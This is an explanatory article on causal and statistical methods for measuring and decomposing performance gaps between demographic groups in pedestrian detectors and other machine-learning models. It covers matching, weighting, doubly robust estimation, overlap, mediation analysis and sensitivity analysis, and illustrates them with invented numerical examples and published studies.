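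Wolman (2025) states in *Unyielding Bias*, the university's article about the research, that Black and Brown pedestrians both broke the rules more often, which is wrong for Brown pedestrians. Testing a detector on two broad skin-tone groups can hide this distinction, because merging Black and Brown pedestrians gives a rule-breaking rate of about 7.8%, close to the white rate, although their separate rates differ by a factor of two.

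Someone who crosses mid-block appears in a different part of the image, perhaps between vehicles, and someone who crosses at night appears in worse light. *Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World* (Haddad and Bhat, 2025), a report to the US Department of Transportation on the same footage, lists jaywalking, night-time and occlusion by large vehicles among the situations in which a vehicle's own sensors are most vulnerable. So group can be linked to image difficulty even at a single intersection.

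The main outcome combines ignoring a signal with crossing in the wrong place, so it does not show how many people were outside the crosswalk. The final model does not include which of the two intersections a person used. One is on a university campus and the other is beside a highway, so some of the difference between groups could come from the sites. The sample includes only 39 people who looked younger than 18, too few to draw conclusions about children. Haddad, quoted by UT Austin, cites earlier research in which a lack of safe pedestrian infrastructure in majority-Black neighbourhoods played a significant role in pedestrian deaths and injuries.

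In the second half of the Austin study, Haddad and colleagues held a mediator constant by including pedestrians' rule-breaking in their model of drivers' behaviour. Drivers failed to yield in 34.8% of encounters with pedestrians who were breaking the rules and 12.4% of encounters with those who were not. With rule-breaking held constant, drivers were 21.9% more likely to fail to yield to men than to women. This is a direct effect, which leaves out the part of men's risk that comes from breaking the rules more often, so it is the right figure for asking whether drivers treat men and women differently. The raw rates are needed to work out how much more often drivers failed to yield to men at these intersections. They were 14.0% for men and 12.0% for women, so drivers failed to yield to men about 17% more often. The two figures also differ because the model adjusts for other factors, such as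 age and skin tone.

### Can race or sex be a cause at all?

The formula with do(X = x) assumes that it makes sense to imagine setting someone's group. The statistician Paul Holland denied this in 1986 with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". On his view, only something that could have happened differently to the same person can be a cause, so race and sex, which are attributes, cannot be causes. An evaluator who accepts this can report how the detector performs on each group and make causal claims about things an experimenter could change, such as lighting or distance, but cannot say that the detector missed someone because that person was Black.

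Other researchers keep the causal question but change what the imagined experiment alters. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) describes a well-known experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the race that employers perceived by changing the names on job applications. This approach suits pedestrian detection well because an evaluator can alter the image instead of the person, as Pathiraja and colleagues did when they varied skin tone in a simulator. The claim is then about a specific change to the pixels. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) argues that researchers should always state when the imagined change happens and what it consists of. Changing a pedestrian's skin tone at the moment of the photograph leaves the street, the hour and the clothing the same, whereas being a different race from birth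 could change all three.

In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed shifting the question to conditions that policy could change. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) describes their position that an estimate of the effect of race can represent an intervention on other variables related to race, if certain assumptions about those variables hold. For a detector, the evaluator could claim that the gap in misses between two neighbourhoods' residents would shrink by a given amount if both neighbourhoods had the same street lighting. A city could use that claim to decide where to put lamps, and people can understand it without imagining a change in a resident's race.

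*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a deeper objection. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow is a separate mechanism that someone could change while leaving the others intact. In the Berkeley admissions graph, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. Separating the two effects assumes that sex would keep its meaning if its link to department choice changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category, so removing them does not leave "sex on its own". They make the same argument about race, and propose diagrams that show what a social category consists of.

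An evaluator who agrees with them can still report a gap at equal distance and in equal light, but can't present it as the pure effect of race and has to argue that each condition held constant isn't part of belonging to the group. Clothing is a hard case because if a style of dress is part of belonging to a group, comparing only people in similar clothes leaves out some of the group's disadvantage. Age raises a similar problem even without any social theory, because being shorter than adults is usually part of being a child.

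Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects Holland's restriction of causes to manipulable variables, arguing that factors such as gender and race have consequences even though they do not fit an experimenter's idea of a cause. He later concluded that researchers "need not distinguish manipulable from non-manipulable variables". On this view, the effect of group is whatever the graph implies when the value of group changes, and an evaluator may claim that effect if the graph is right. Pearl's argument predates Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's and answers Holland better than it answers them, because they object to the graph's separate arrows and not to the lack of an experiment.

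For a pedestrian detector, their objection is weakest at the last step, from image to detection, because the detector responds to physical features such as brightness and shape, which an evaluator can change one at a time. The objection is much stronger for the earlier steps, where the evaluator has to decide whether neighbourhood, time of day or clothing is separate from the group.

Pfohl and colleagues avoid the dispute by drawing no arrows from group to other variables. In their graphs, a two-headed arrow between group and another variable means that some unobserved factor behind that variable is distributed differently across groups. The evaluator uses knowledge of how the data arose to choose control variables, then tests whether performance still differs between groups once those variables have the same distribution in each group. If the difference disappears, the evaluator can conclude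 that the control variables account for the gap, under the assumptions made about how the data arose, without claiming that group caused anything.

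## How is a gap adjusted, and what does the adjusted number mean?

Direct standardisation works only if there are few conditions to equalise. Five conditions with four levels each make 1,024 strata, and Wilson and colleagues had 100 darker-skinned people in their validation images, so almost all the strata would contain nobody from that group. Evaluators with many conditions use matching, weighting or regression, or combine weighting with regression. All of these methods assume that the evaluator has recorded every condition that needs equalising, and none can test that assumption.

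The invented test with near and far pedestrians shows what each method does. Group A had 900 people near the camera and 100 far away, and group B had 300 near and 700 far. The detector missed 6% of A's near pedestrians and 40% of its far ones, compared with 5% and 35% for B. The raw gap, B's miss rate minus A's, was 16.6 points. When both groups were weighted to their combined mix of near and far pedestrians, the gap was −2.6 points.

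### Matching

Matching pairs each member of one group with the most similar member of the other and compares the two. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, 2023) tried this in the simulator CARLA, where pedestrians come from a fixed set of 3D models called assets. They trained a network to label every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or person. They then scored it on 24,424 pedestrians by the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true pixels. The network scored much worse on some assets than on others.

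For each pedestrian in the smaller group, they looked for the pedestrian in the other group who was most similar in distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. They rescaled these features to run from 0 to 1 and discarded any pair whose combined difference exceeded 0.2. These are the results for the two weakest assets, numbers 9 and 23, against the four strongest:

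| Weak asset | Strong asset | Raw gap in IoU | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| 9 | 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| 23 | 4 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 23 | 8 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 23 | 24 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 23 | 26 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Asset 9 had mostly appeared in difficult conditions, and its gap nearly disappeared after adjustment. Asset 23's gap grew. Gannamaneni and colleagues concluded that generating more training images of asset 9 would do little good, while more images of asset 23 could help.

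Two of their choices limit what the matched gaps mean. They included only pedestrians whom the network had at least partly found, so a group could show no gap even if the network missed its members completely more often. They also matched on box size and pixel count, which depend on the person's body as well as on the scene. If asset 9 is a small figure, the matching removed part of its disadvantage.

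They also ran a check worth copying, testing whether the recorded features predict performance. When they paired pedestrians at random, the differences in IoU had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on a single feature reduced this by up to 13%, and adding more features reduced it further, with diminishing returns. If matching had barely changed the spread, the features would have had little to do with difficulty, and there would have been little point in equalising them.

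Close matches are hard to find when there are many conditions. The usual solution is the propensity score, which is the probability that a person belongs to a group given the conditions. An evaluator could train a classifier to estimate, from the distance, light and obstacles, the probability that a pedestrian is a child, and then pair children with adults who have nearly the same score. Shiba and Kawahara (2021), in *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, explain that if equalising all the conditions would remove the confounding, equalising the propensity score does too.

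The classifier's scores should be judged by whether the matched groups have similar conditions, not by how well they predict the group. A feature that predicts the group but doesn't influence detection only makes the estimate noisier. A common rule accepts a difference in averages of less than 0.1 standard deviations for each condition. If the groups still differ, the evaluator can lower the caliper, which is the maximum difference in scores allowed within a pair.

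Matching drops everyone without a partner, so its result applies only to the people who remain. In the invented test, pairing people one to one at the same distance gives 300 near pairs and 100 far pairs and leaves out 1,200 of the 2,000 people. The detector misses 14.5% of the matched members of A and 12.5% of the matched members of B. The gap is −2.0 points rather than −2.6 because three-quarters of the matched people are near the camera.

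### Weighting

Inverse-probability weighting keeps everyone but counts some people more than others. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the probability that someone in the same conditions belongs to that person's group. In the invented test, only 100 of the 800 far people belong to group A, so each of them counts eight times, and each near member of B counts four times. After weighting, both groups have the equivalent of 1,200 near and 800 far people, and their miss rates are 19.6% and 17.0%. This matches the result of direct standardisation, but weighting also works with continuous conditions such as distance in metres, because a classifier can estimate the probabilities.

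The method becomes unstable when a group is rare in some conditions. The 100 far members of A carry 40% of that group's total weight, so one extra miss among them raises the group's adjusted miss rate by 0.4 points. The method divides by the estimated probability, so a person with a probability of 1% would count a hundred times. For the same reason, classifier errors do the most damage where the group is rare, as Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) show in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*. Evaluators can rescale the weights in each group so that they add up correctly, which usually makes the estimate steadier. They can also cap the largest weights, but then the groups' conditions are no longer fully equal.

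### Regression, and people who appear more than once

In regression, the evaluator fits a formula that predicts the chance of a miss from the conditions. Zhang and colleagues describe a version with a separate formula for each group. The evaluator applies both formulas to every person in the test set, as if everyone belonged first to one group and then to the other, and subtracts the average predicted miss rates. The result is an adjusted gap in percentage points under the test set's own mix of conditions. Many researchers instead fit one logistic regression with a term for group and report that term's coefficient. The coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so adjustment can change it even without confounding. This approach also assumes that the odds ratio is the same in every condition, unless the formula includes interactions between group and conditions.

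Regression can give wrong results if the formula has the wrong shape. A detector may find nearly everyone up to 30 metres and then get worse quickly, and a formula that is linear in distance will fit neither range. The error matters most in conditions where a group is rare, because there the average depends on predictions rather than observed people. If the test set has no adults on dark roads, regression still produces a miss rate for them by extrapolating from adults elsewhere, and the result is not flagged as an extrapolation.

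Ordinary regression also treats every observation as independent, which is rarely true. In video, the same pedestrian appears in many frames. In the street images used in *Occlusion for Free*, 26 detections of largely hidden people between 5 and 10 metres away came from only 10 people. If those 10 happen to be hard to detect, treating them as 26 separate cases makes the result look more certain than it is. The paper therefore calculates its confidence intervals by resampling pedestrians instead of detections.

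Regression can handle this with a random effect, an extra number for each person that makes all of that person's cases a little easier or harder. The regression assumes these numbers follow a bell curve and estimates its width. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) used one random effect per speaker in speech recognition. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, extended the method to control for sentence content. Liu tested the model Qwen2-Audio on two sets of recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read-aloud speech. The table gives men's word error rate divided by women's, with 95% confidence intervals.

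| Regression | Test-Clean, 40 speakers | Test-Other, 33 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for speakers | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.79) | 1.16 (1.09 to 1.24) |
| Random effect for each speaker | 0.78 (0.60 to 1.01) | 1.13 (0.88 to 1.45) |
| Speaker effect and sentence content | 0.80 (0.62 to 1.04) | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.29) |

Without the speaker effect, the model seems significantly worse for women on Test-Clean and for men on Test-Other. With it, neither difference is significant. Liu concludes that the original gaps came largely from individual speakers and sentences, not gender. That fits Test-Other, where the gap almost disappeared. On Test-Clean, men still had about 20% fewer errors after all the controls, and the main change was a wider interval, so those results show only that 40 speakers are too few to settle the question.

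In a simulation, Liu gave synthetic female voices 800 of 1,000 hard questions and male voices 800 of 1,000 easy ones, and generated scores that depended only on question difficulty. Male voices appeared to score 12% higher. Controlling for question content brought the ratio of male to female scores to 1.00. Regression worked here because the evaluator had the wording of each question, which revealed its difficulty.

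Pedestrians in the same image share a street, a camera and the light, so an evaluator may want to include an effect for each image. A random effect assumes that an image's difficulty is unrelated to which groups appear in it, and that assumption is often in doubt. The alternative is to estimate a separate, unrestricted effect for every image, so that children and adults are compared only within the same image. This holds place and time of day constant without measuring either, but it can use only images that include both groups.

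### Combining weighting and regression

Weighting needs a correct model of who appears in which conditions, and regression needs a correct model of how the conditions affect misses. Doubly robust estimation uses both models and gives the right answer if either one is correct. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* sets out the usual formula. For the adjusted miss rate of group a it is:

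average of μ(V) over all n people + (1/n) × Σ (miss − μ(V)) / P(a | V)

V stands for the recorded conditions, μ(V) is the regression's predicted miss rate for a member of group a in those conditions, and P(a | V) is the probability that a person in those conditions belongs to group a. The sum runs over the members of group a only, and "miss" is 1 if the detector missed the person and 0 if not. The first part is the regression estimate, and the second part uses the weights to correct the regression's errors.

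Suppose the regression in the invented test ignores distance and predicts a 9.4% miss rate for everyone in group A. The detector actually missed A's near members 3.4 points less often than that and its far members 30.6 points more often. After weighting, 60% of the group is near and 40% far, so the correction is −2.0 + 12.2 = 10.2 points. Adding it to 9.4% gives 19.6%, which is correct. Now suppose the regression is right about both distances, but the evaluator wrongly assumes that half the people at each distance belong to A. The regression's errors then average zero at each distance, so the correction is zero despite the wrong weights, and the answer is again 19.6%.

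In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, doubly robust methods protected better against a wrong model than weighting or regression alone, and a regression fitted with inverse-probability weights did best. The simulations assumed that the researcher had measured every confounder. If half the adults in a test set wear reflective jackets and nobody recorded it, doubly robust methods can't adjust for the jackets any more than the other methods can.

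### When the groups do not share the same conditions

Comparing two groups requires overlap, meaning that members of both appear in every condition being compared. If children cross a dark road and adults never do, the data cannot show how often the detector would miss an adult there. Matching drops the children on that road. Weighting has no adults there to weight, and if a single adult does appear, that adult gets an enormous weight. Regression extrapolates from adults on other roads. Matching at least makes the problem visible, because the evaluator can count the people it left out.

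A report should give that count for each group, along with the conditions those people were in and the detector's miss rate for them. The unmatched people can also be informative. Gannamaneni and colleagues split the pedestrians of asset 4 into those who had been matched with a pedestrian of asset 9 and those who had not. The matched pedestrians had an average IoU of 0.41, and the rest had 0.60. Much of asset 4's advantage therefore came from scenes in which asset 9 seldom appeared.

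The evaluator can also calculate how much the missing comparison could change the gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children are in conditions where no adult appears, and the detector misses 60 of them. Among the other 900, the adjusted gap is 5 points. The miss rate for adults in the missing conditions would be between 0% and 100%, so the gap there is between −40 and +60 points. The gap for all 1,000 children is then between 0.5 and 10.5 points. This range is wide, but it requires no extrapolation.

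*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) compares the groups on the conditions they share. If p and q are the fractions of each group in a given condition, that condition's share of the comparison is proportional to p × q / (p + q). This share is large where both groups are common and zero where either is absent. To estimate the weights, the evaluator trains a classifier to predict people's group from their conditions, then weights each person by the probability that they belong to the other group, after correcting for any difference in group sizes.

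In the invented test, this shared mix is 72% near and 28% far. The table shows how the choice of mix changes the adjusted gap.

| Mix of conditions | Near | A missed | B missed | Gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups combined | 60% | 19.6% | 17.0% | −2.6 |
| One-to-one matched pairs | 75% | 14.5% | 12.5% | −2.0 |
| Cai and colleagues' shared mix | 72% | 15.5% | 13.4% | −2.1 |
| Group B's own mix | 30% | 29.8% | 26.0% | −3.8 |

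All four gaps are correct, but for different mixes. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) makes a similar point about estimates of the effect of race. Researchers can compare the races at each shared profile of other characteristics and then average the differences, or they can average each race over its own profiles and then subtract. The two results generally differ for purely arithmetical reasons. In the invented test, the first procedure gives the gaps in the table, and the second gives the raw gap of 16.6 points.

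The shared mix also splits the raw gap into three parts. Moving group A from its own mix to the shared mix raises its miss rate from 9.4% to 15.5% (+6.1 points). Switching from A to B under the shared mix lowers it to 13.4% (−2.1 points). Moving B from the shared mix to its own raises it to 26.0% (+12.6 points). Cai and colleagues say that the division between the first and last parts can be somewhat arbitrary, but a large last part suggests that the detector struggles in conditions where group B is common and group A is rare, so the developers should collect more images of those conditions.

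A large middle part may mean that the evaluator has left something out. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately withholding education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method attributed a substantial part of the drop to differences between people with the same recorded characteristics, and adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Similarly, an adjusted gap between children and adults that remains at equal distance and in equal light could come from a third condition that nobody recorded.

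### Do the conditions account for the gap?

Pfohl and colleagues turn adjustment into a test of whether the chosen control variables account for a group's score. It compares the group with the whole test population, weighted to have the group's conditions, in these steps:

1. Choose the control variables V.
2. Train a classifier to estimate P(a | V), the probability that a person with a given V belongs to group a.
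3. Weight everyone in the test set, including the group's own members, by P(a | V). The weighted population then has the group's distribution of V.
4. Calculate the weighted population's performance, M_a.
5. Subtract it from the group's own performance to get T_a.

For group B in the invented test, the weights are 0.25 for near people and 0.875 for far ones. The 1,200 near people then count as 300 and the 800 far people as 700, which matches B's mix of near and far people. The detector missed 5.75% of all near people and 35.6% of all far people, so M_B is 0.3 × 5.75% + 0.7 × 35.6% = 26.7%. B's own miss rate is 26.0%, so T_B is 26.0% − 26.7% = −0.7 points.

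Checking whether T_a is zero tests for conditional independence. Two things are independent given V if, once V is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Suppose the model's scores and the true outcomes are independent of group given V. Then within each condition the group performs like everyone else, so averaging everyone's performance over the group's own mix of conditions gives the group's own score, and T_a is zero. If T_a differs from zero by more than chance allows, the independence doesn't hold, and group is still related to performance after controlling for V. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, Pfohl and colleagues calculate confidence intervals from 10,000 resamplings of the test data.

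A T_a of zero is less conclusive than a nonzero one. If a detector misses women more often than men at night and less often by day, the differences can cancel and leave T_a at zero. The evaluator should therefore also look at the main conditions one at a time.

T_a also understates the size of a gap, because the comparison population includes the group itself. Group B makes up seven-eighths of the far people, so comparing its far members with everyone far away mostly compares them with themselves. As a result, T_B is −0.7, while the adjusted gap under B's mix is −3.8. T_a's weights always lie between 0 and 1, so no one person can dominate the result. But any condition containing only one group adds zero to T_a, so poor overlap makes a gap look accounted for when we can't tell from the data whether it is.

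### What the controls can account for

Pfohl and colleagues studied models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. Even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups, and which control accounts for the inequality depends on how the groups differ.

Under covariate shift, the inputs differ between groups, but their relationship to the outcome is the same. For example, one group of patients may be older, while the risk at any given age is the same in both. Under label shift, the outcome is more common in one group, but among people with the same outcome, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups. The table shows when a control is guaranteed to account for the gap.

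| How the groups differ | Controlling for the inputs | Controlling for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes, for any model that does not receive group as an input. A model that does receive it must be the best possible one | No guarantee |
| Label shift | No guarantee | Yes, for any model that does not receive group as an input |
| Other differences, such as a disease with different symptoms in each group | No guarantee | No guarantee |

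Controlling for the model's own risk score works in all three rows if the model takes group as an input and is the best possible model. The gap then comes entirely from one group having more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. These results assume that the data represent the people the model will be used on, so the way test cases were selected can invalidate the results.

The team confirmed the pattern in simulations and then turned to census records from California, where nobody knows the true causal graph. One model predicted whether working adults earned more than $50,000 a year, using about 950,000 records. The other predicted whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, using about 730,000. Outcomes differed widely between racial and ethnic groups. In the first sample, about 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000. In the second, 51%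 of Black people and 29% of Asian people had public insurance.

For income, knowing a person's race or ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly, and controlling for the other inputs accounted for much of the performance gap. For public insurance, knowing race or ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally did not account for the gaps. This is probably because people with the same recorded age, income and education differed by group in ways that affect insurance but do not appear in the data. An evaluator may therefore need to treat equally large raw gaps in the two tasks differently.

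A group's small size is another possible cause. The income model was poorly calibrated for the 8,910 people in the category "Other", meaning its predicted probabilities did not match how often those people had the higher income. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the single model may have fitted this group badly because the group was so small.

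### A gap with an explanation can still be a fault

Passing the test does not show that a model is good, because under covariate shift even a useless model can pass. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a difference caused by too little training data on one group can therefore be mistaken for one that even the best model would have.

This could happen with the detector on the street near the school. Weighting all pedestrians to match the children's positions gives the old detector a miss rate of 33%, the same as for the children, so T for children is zero and obstacles account for the whole gap. But the new detector missed only 9% of the children, so the developers could have fixed most of the problem, and their failure to do so affected children most. To find out whether a gap is avoidable, the evaluator has to compare the detector with a better one, or retrain it on more images of the conditions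 where it fails.

The test is simpler for pedestrian detection than for these prediction tasks. Every case in a miss-rate comparison is a real person, so the true outcome is always "yes" and controlling for it changes nothing. Controlling for the detector's confidence would be circular, because the detector misses a person when its confidence is low. V therefore consists only of the scene conditions (distance, light and obstacles). The evaluator uses them to estimate the probability that each pedestrian is a child, weights all pedestrians by that probability, and compares the weighted miss rate with the children's actual miss rate.

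Using the whole image as V would make T zero for any detector, even though the image contains every condition at once. A photograph usually shows whether someone is a child, so the probability of being a child would be close to 0 or 1 for everyone, and each child would be compared only with other children. Pfohl and colleagues call this subgroup separability. A short list of conditions avoids the problem, but their guarantee about covariate shift no longer applies, because the list leaves out much of what the detector sees. If T is not zero, the detector may handle children less well, or the children's scenes may be harder in some way that the list omits.

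### Searching for the places where groups differ

All of these methods average over the conditions that the evaluator lists, so the overall gap can be small even when the gap in one part of the data is severe. In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) propose an algorithm, DiffSub, that looks for differential subgroups, which are slices of the data that contain members of both groups and in which their outcomes differ unusually. DiffSub describes each slice by a readable rule, such as a range of ages combined with a range of cholesterol levels.

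DiffSub searches for the rule that maximises this quantity:

generality × exceptionality − λ × covariate dependence

Generality is the geometric mean of the shares of the two groups that fall inside the slice, raised to an adjustable power. It is zero if either group is absent, so the chosen slice must contain both. Exceptionality measures how far apart the two groups' outcomes are within the slice. Covariate dependence measures how much the outcome still varies with the other recorded features inside the slice, and λ sets how heavily this dependence counts against the slice. Without this penalty, the algorithm might choose a slice where the gap exists only because one group has harder cases. In a benchmark where the true effects of a treatment are known, removing the penalty raised the error of the estimated effects from 1.73 to 3.77.

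In hospital data on Covid-19, DiffSub found that men died much more often than women among patients who had diabetes, did not have high blood pressure or cerebrovascular disease, and were not Black. This slice's overall death rate was unremarkable, so a method that looks for unusually high death rates would have missed it. Xu and Vreeken also compared the errors of two models that predict income. Among people without a PhD who had medium to high capital gains, the simpler model was wrong 20% of the time and the more flexible one 3%.

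An evaluator could use the same search on a pedestrian test set with recorded distance, light and occlusion. Xu and Vreeken present its results as hypotheses that need outside confirmation, and the Berkeley study shows that a search through many slices will find large gaps by chance. The evaluator should therefore test any slice the search finds again on new images.

They also prove that if group affects the outcome only through the recorded features, no slice can have both a covariate dependence of zero and a difference between the groups. For example, if the detector's miss rate in some slice did not vary with distance, light or occlusion, but it still missed children more often than adults there, those conditions alone could not explain the age gap. In real data the dependence is never exactly zero, so such a slice would be evidence, but not proof, that age affects the miss rate in some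 other way.

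## How much of a gap runs through size, occlusion or lighting?

With street and hour held constant, the gap between groups still includes the effects of traits that come with group membership, such as a child's smaller body. Mediation analysis splits that gap into the part that runs through a chosen mediator, such as size, and the part that does not. An evaluator could use it to find out whether a detector misses children because they look small or because it does worse on children at any size.

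### Direct and indirect effects

In this example, adults are group 0, children are group 1, and the mediator is the size of the bounding box, either "small" or "large". R(g, m) is the miss rate of group g at size m, and P(m | g) is the share of group g with boxes of that size. Suppose all the photographs come from the same streets at the same hours, so that only the effects of age link group with detection. Each Σ is a sum over the sizes.

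| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Σ R(1, m) P(m \| 1) − Σ R(0, m) P(m \| 0) | The whole gap |
| Controlled direct effect at size m | R(1, m) − R(0, m) | The gap if everyone had a box of size m |
| Natural direct effect | Σ [R(1, m) − R(0, m)] P(m \| 0) | The gap if children had the boxes they would have had as adults |
| Natural indirect effect | Σ R(0, m) [P(m \| 1) − P(m \| 0)] | The rise in adults' miss rate if adults had children's box sizes |
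| Interaction | Σ [R(1, m) − R(0, m)] [P(m \| 1) − P(m \| 0)] | The extra misses that occur only when both differences are present |

The last three add up to the total effect. An evaluator who has recorded confounders applies the formulas at each value of the confounders and averages the results.

The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the protein does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

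Here is an invented test of a pedestrian detector:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Share with small boxes | 30% | 80% |
| Missed, small boxes | 30% | 42% |
| Missed, large boxes | 8% | 14% |
| Missed in total | 14.6% | 36.4% |

The total gap is 21.8 points, of which the natural direct effect accounts for 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.8 points. Small boxes are 50 points more common among children, so the natural indirect effect is 30% × 0.5 − 8% × 0.5 = 11.0 points and the interaction is 12 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 points.

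| Number | For a developer | For a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 21.8 | The size of the problem, without its cause | How much more often the detector misses children |
| Direct, 7.8 | The detector would miss more children even at adult sizes, so more training images of children may help | The part of the gap that a manufacturer cannot put down to size |
| Indirect, 11.0 | The detector is weak on small figures of any age, so a sharper camera may help | A danger that children face because they are small |
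| Interaction, 3.0 | Small children are a particular weakness, and fixing either problem removes this part | Neither cause alone produces it |
| Controlled direct, 6 (large) and 12 (small) | Images of small children are the most urgent to collect | The gap would still be 6 points if a better camera made every box large |

Lowering children's miss rates to the adults' rates at each size would close 10.8 points of the gap (the direct part plus the interaction). Giving children the adults' mix of sizes would close 14.0 points (the indirect part plus the interaction). The two figures sum to more than the whole gap because both include the interaction.

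Researchers define the indirect effect in two ways. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the baseline group's outcomes, which gives 11.0 points here. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, uses the other group's outcomes, which gives 14.0. For the same table, Kitagawa's two-part method splits the interaction equally between the parts, giving 12.5 points for size and 9.3 for the rest.

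Tyler VanderWeele also splits the direct effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas for his four-way decomposition, which starts from a reference level of the mediator. With large boxes as the reference, 6.0 of the 7.8 points are the gap children would face if every box were large. The other 1.8 arise because the gap is wider for small boxes, and some children would have small boxes even at adult sizes. Box size is therefore a mediator, because it carries part of the effect of age. It also changes how large that effect is, which makes it what *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), following the psychologists Baron and Kenny, calls a moderator.

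### What has to be true

The arithmetic works on any table. Reading the parts as effects requires four assumptions:

1. No unrecorded factor influences both who appears in the image and whether the detector finds them.
2. No unrecorded factor influences both box size and detection.
3. No unrecorded factor influences both who appears in the image and box size.
4. Group does not influence any common cause of box size and detection, even a recorded one.

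The controlled direct effect requires only assumptions 1 and 2, while the natural effects require all four. An evaluator with a simulator can satisfy assumptions 1 and 3 by randomly choosing whether a child or an adult stands at each spot. This randomization doesn't help with assumption 2, because the spot still affects both box size and visibility.

Assumption 4 often fails for pedestrians. Parked cars hide more of a short person, so children tend to be more occluded than adults. If annotators draw boxes only around the visible part of the body, occlusion both shrinks the box and makes the person harder to find. Recording occlusion doesn't solve this, because VanderWeele and Chiba explain in *Sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects* that when the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, the data cannot determine the natural effects, even if that cause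 is measured.

Distance shows how a failure of assumption 2 can distort the result. Suppose children and adults in the invented test stand at the same distances, but nobody recorded them. Everyone nearby has a large box and everyone far away has a small one. At middle distance, adults have large boxes and children have small ones. These miss rates reproduce the invented table exactly:

| Distance | Share of each group | Adults missed | Children missed |
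|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 20% | 3% (large) | 14% (large) |
| Middle | 50% | 10% (large) | 36% (small) |
| Far | 30% | 30% (small) | 52% (small) |

The original table showed a gap of 12 points among people with small boxes. But all the adults with small boxes are far away, while most of the children with small boxes are at middle distance, where fewer objects stand in front of them. The gap between children and adults who are both far away is 22 points. Among people nearby, it is 11 points, not 6.

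No child at middle distance has a large box, so the data cannot show how often the detector would miss one. If the gap there lies between the other two, the direct effect is 14.3 to 19.8 points, not 7.8, and size accounts for 2.0 to 7.5 points, not 14.0. Based on the 14.0 figure, the evaluator would have told the developer to buy a sharper camera, even though most of the gap came from how the detector handled children.

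### How wrong could the split be?

An evaluator who suspects a hidden factor can calculate how much damage it could do. One method needs two guesses, both about people with the same box size. G is how many times more common some level of the factor could be in one group than in the other. D is how many times higher children's miss rate is at the factor's worst level than at its best. The children's miss rate that enters the direct effect can then be wrong by at most this factor, in either direction:

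B = (G × D) / (G + D − 1)

In the distance example, all the adults with small boxes are far away but only 37.5% of the children with small boxes are, so G is 2.67. The detector misses 52% of these children when they are far away and 36% at middle distance, so D is 1.44. B is then 1.24. Multiplying the 42% overall miss rate for children with small boxes by 1.24 gives 52%, the miss rate for those far away.

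The evaluator usually doesn't know G or D, so they try several values. If the children in the invented test had adults' box sizes, their miss rate would be 14.6% + 7.8 points = 22.4%. Dividing and multiplying that rate by B gives a range for the direct effect.

| G and D | B | Direct effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 5.3 to 10.6 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.2 to 15.3 |
| 2.44 | 1.53 | 0 to 19.8 |

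The last row gives the E-value, the smallest strength at which a hidden factor could account for the whole effect. The formula is ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1)), and the ratio here is 22.4 / 14.6 = 1.53. In *Occlusion for Free*, occlusion had a much stronger effect than the E-value. But the hidden factor must also be distributed very unequally between children and adults with the same box size, which is less common. The formula also assumes that group does not influence the hidden factor, so it covers distance but not occlusion caused by being short.

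### How far would the gap close?

The natural direct effect combines a child's chance of being missed with the box that the same child would have had as an adult, and no experiment could produce both at once. Naimi et al. (2014) describe the long dispute in epidemiology over whether such "cross-world" quantities are worth estimating, since they need untestable assumptions and their practical meaning is unclear.

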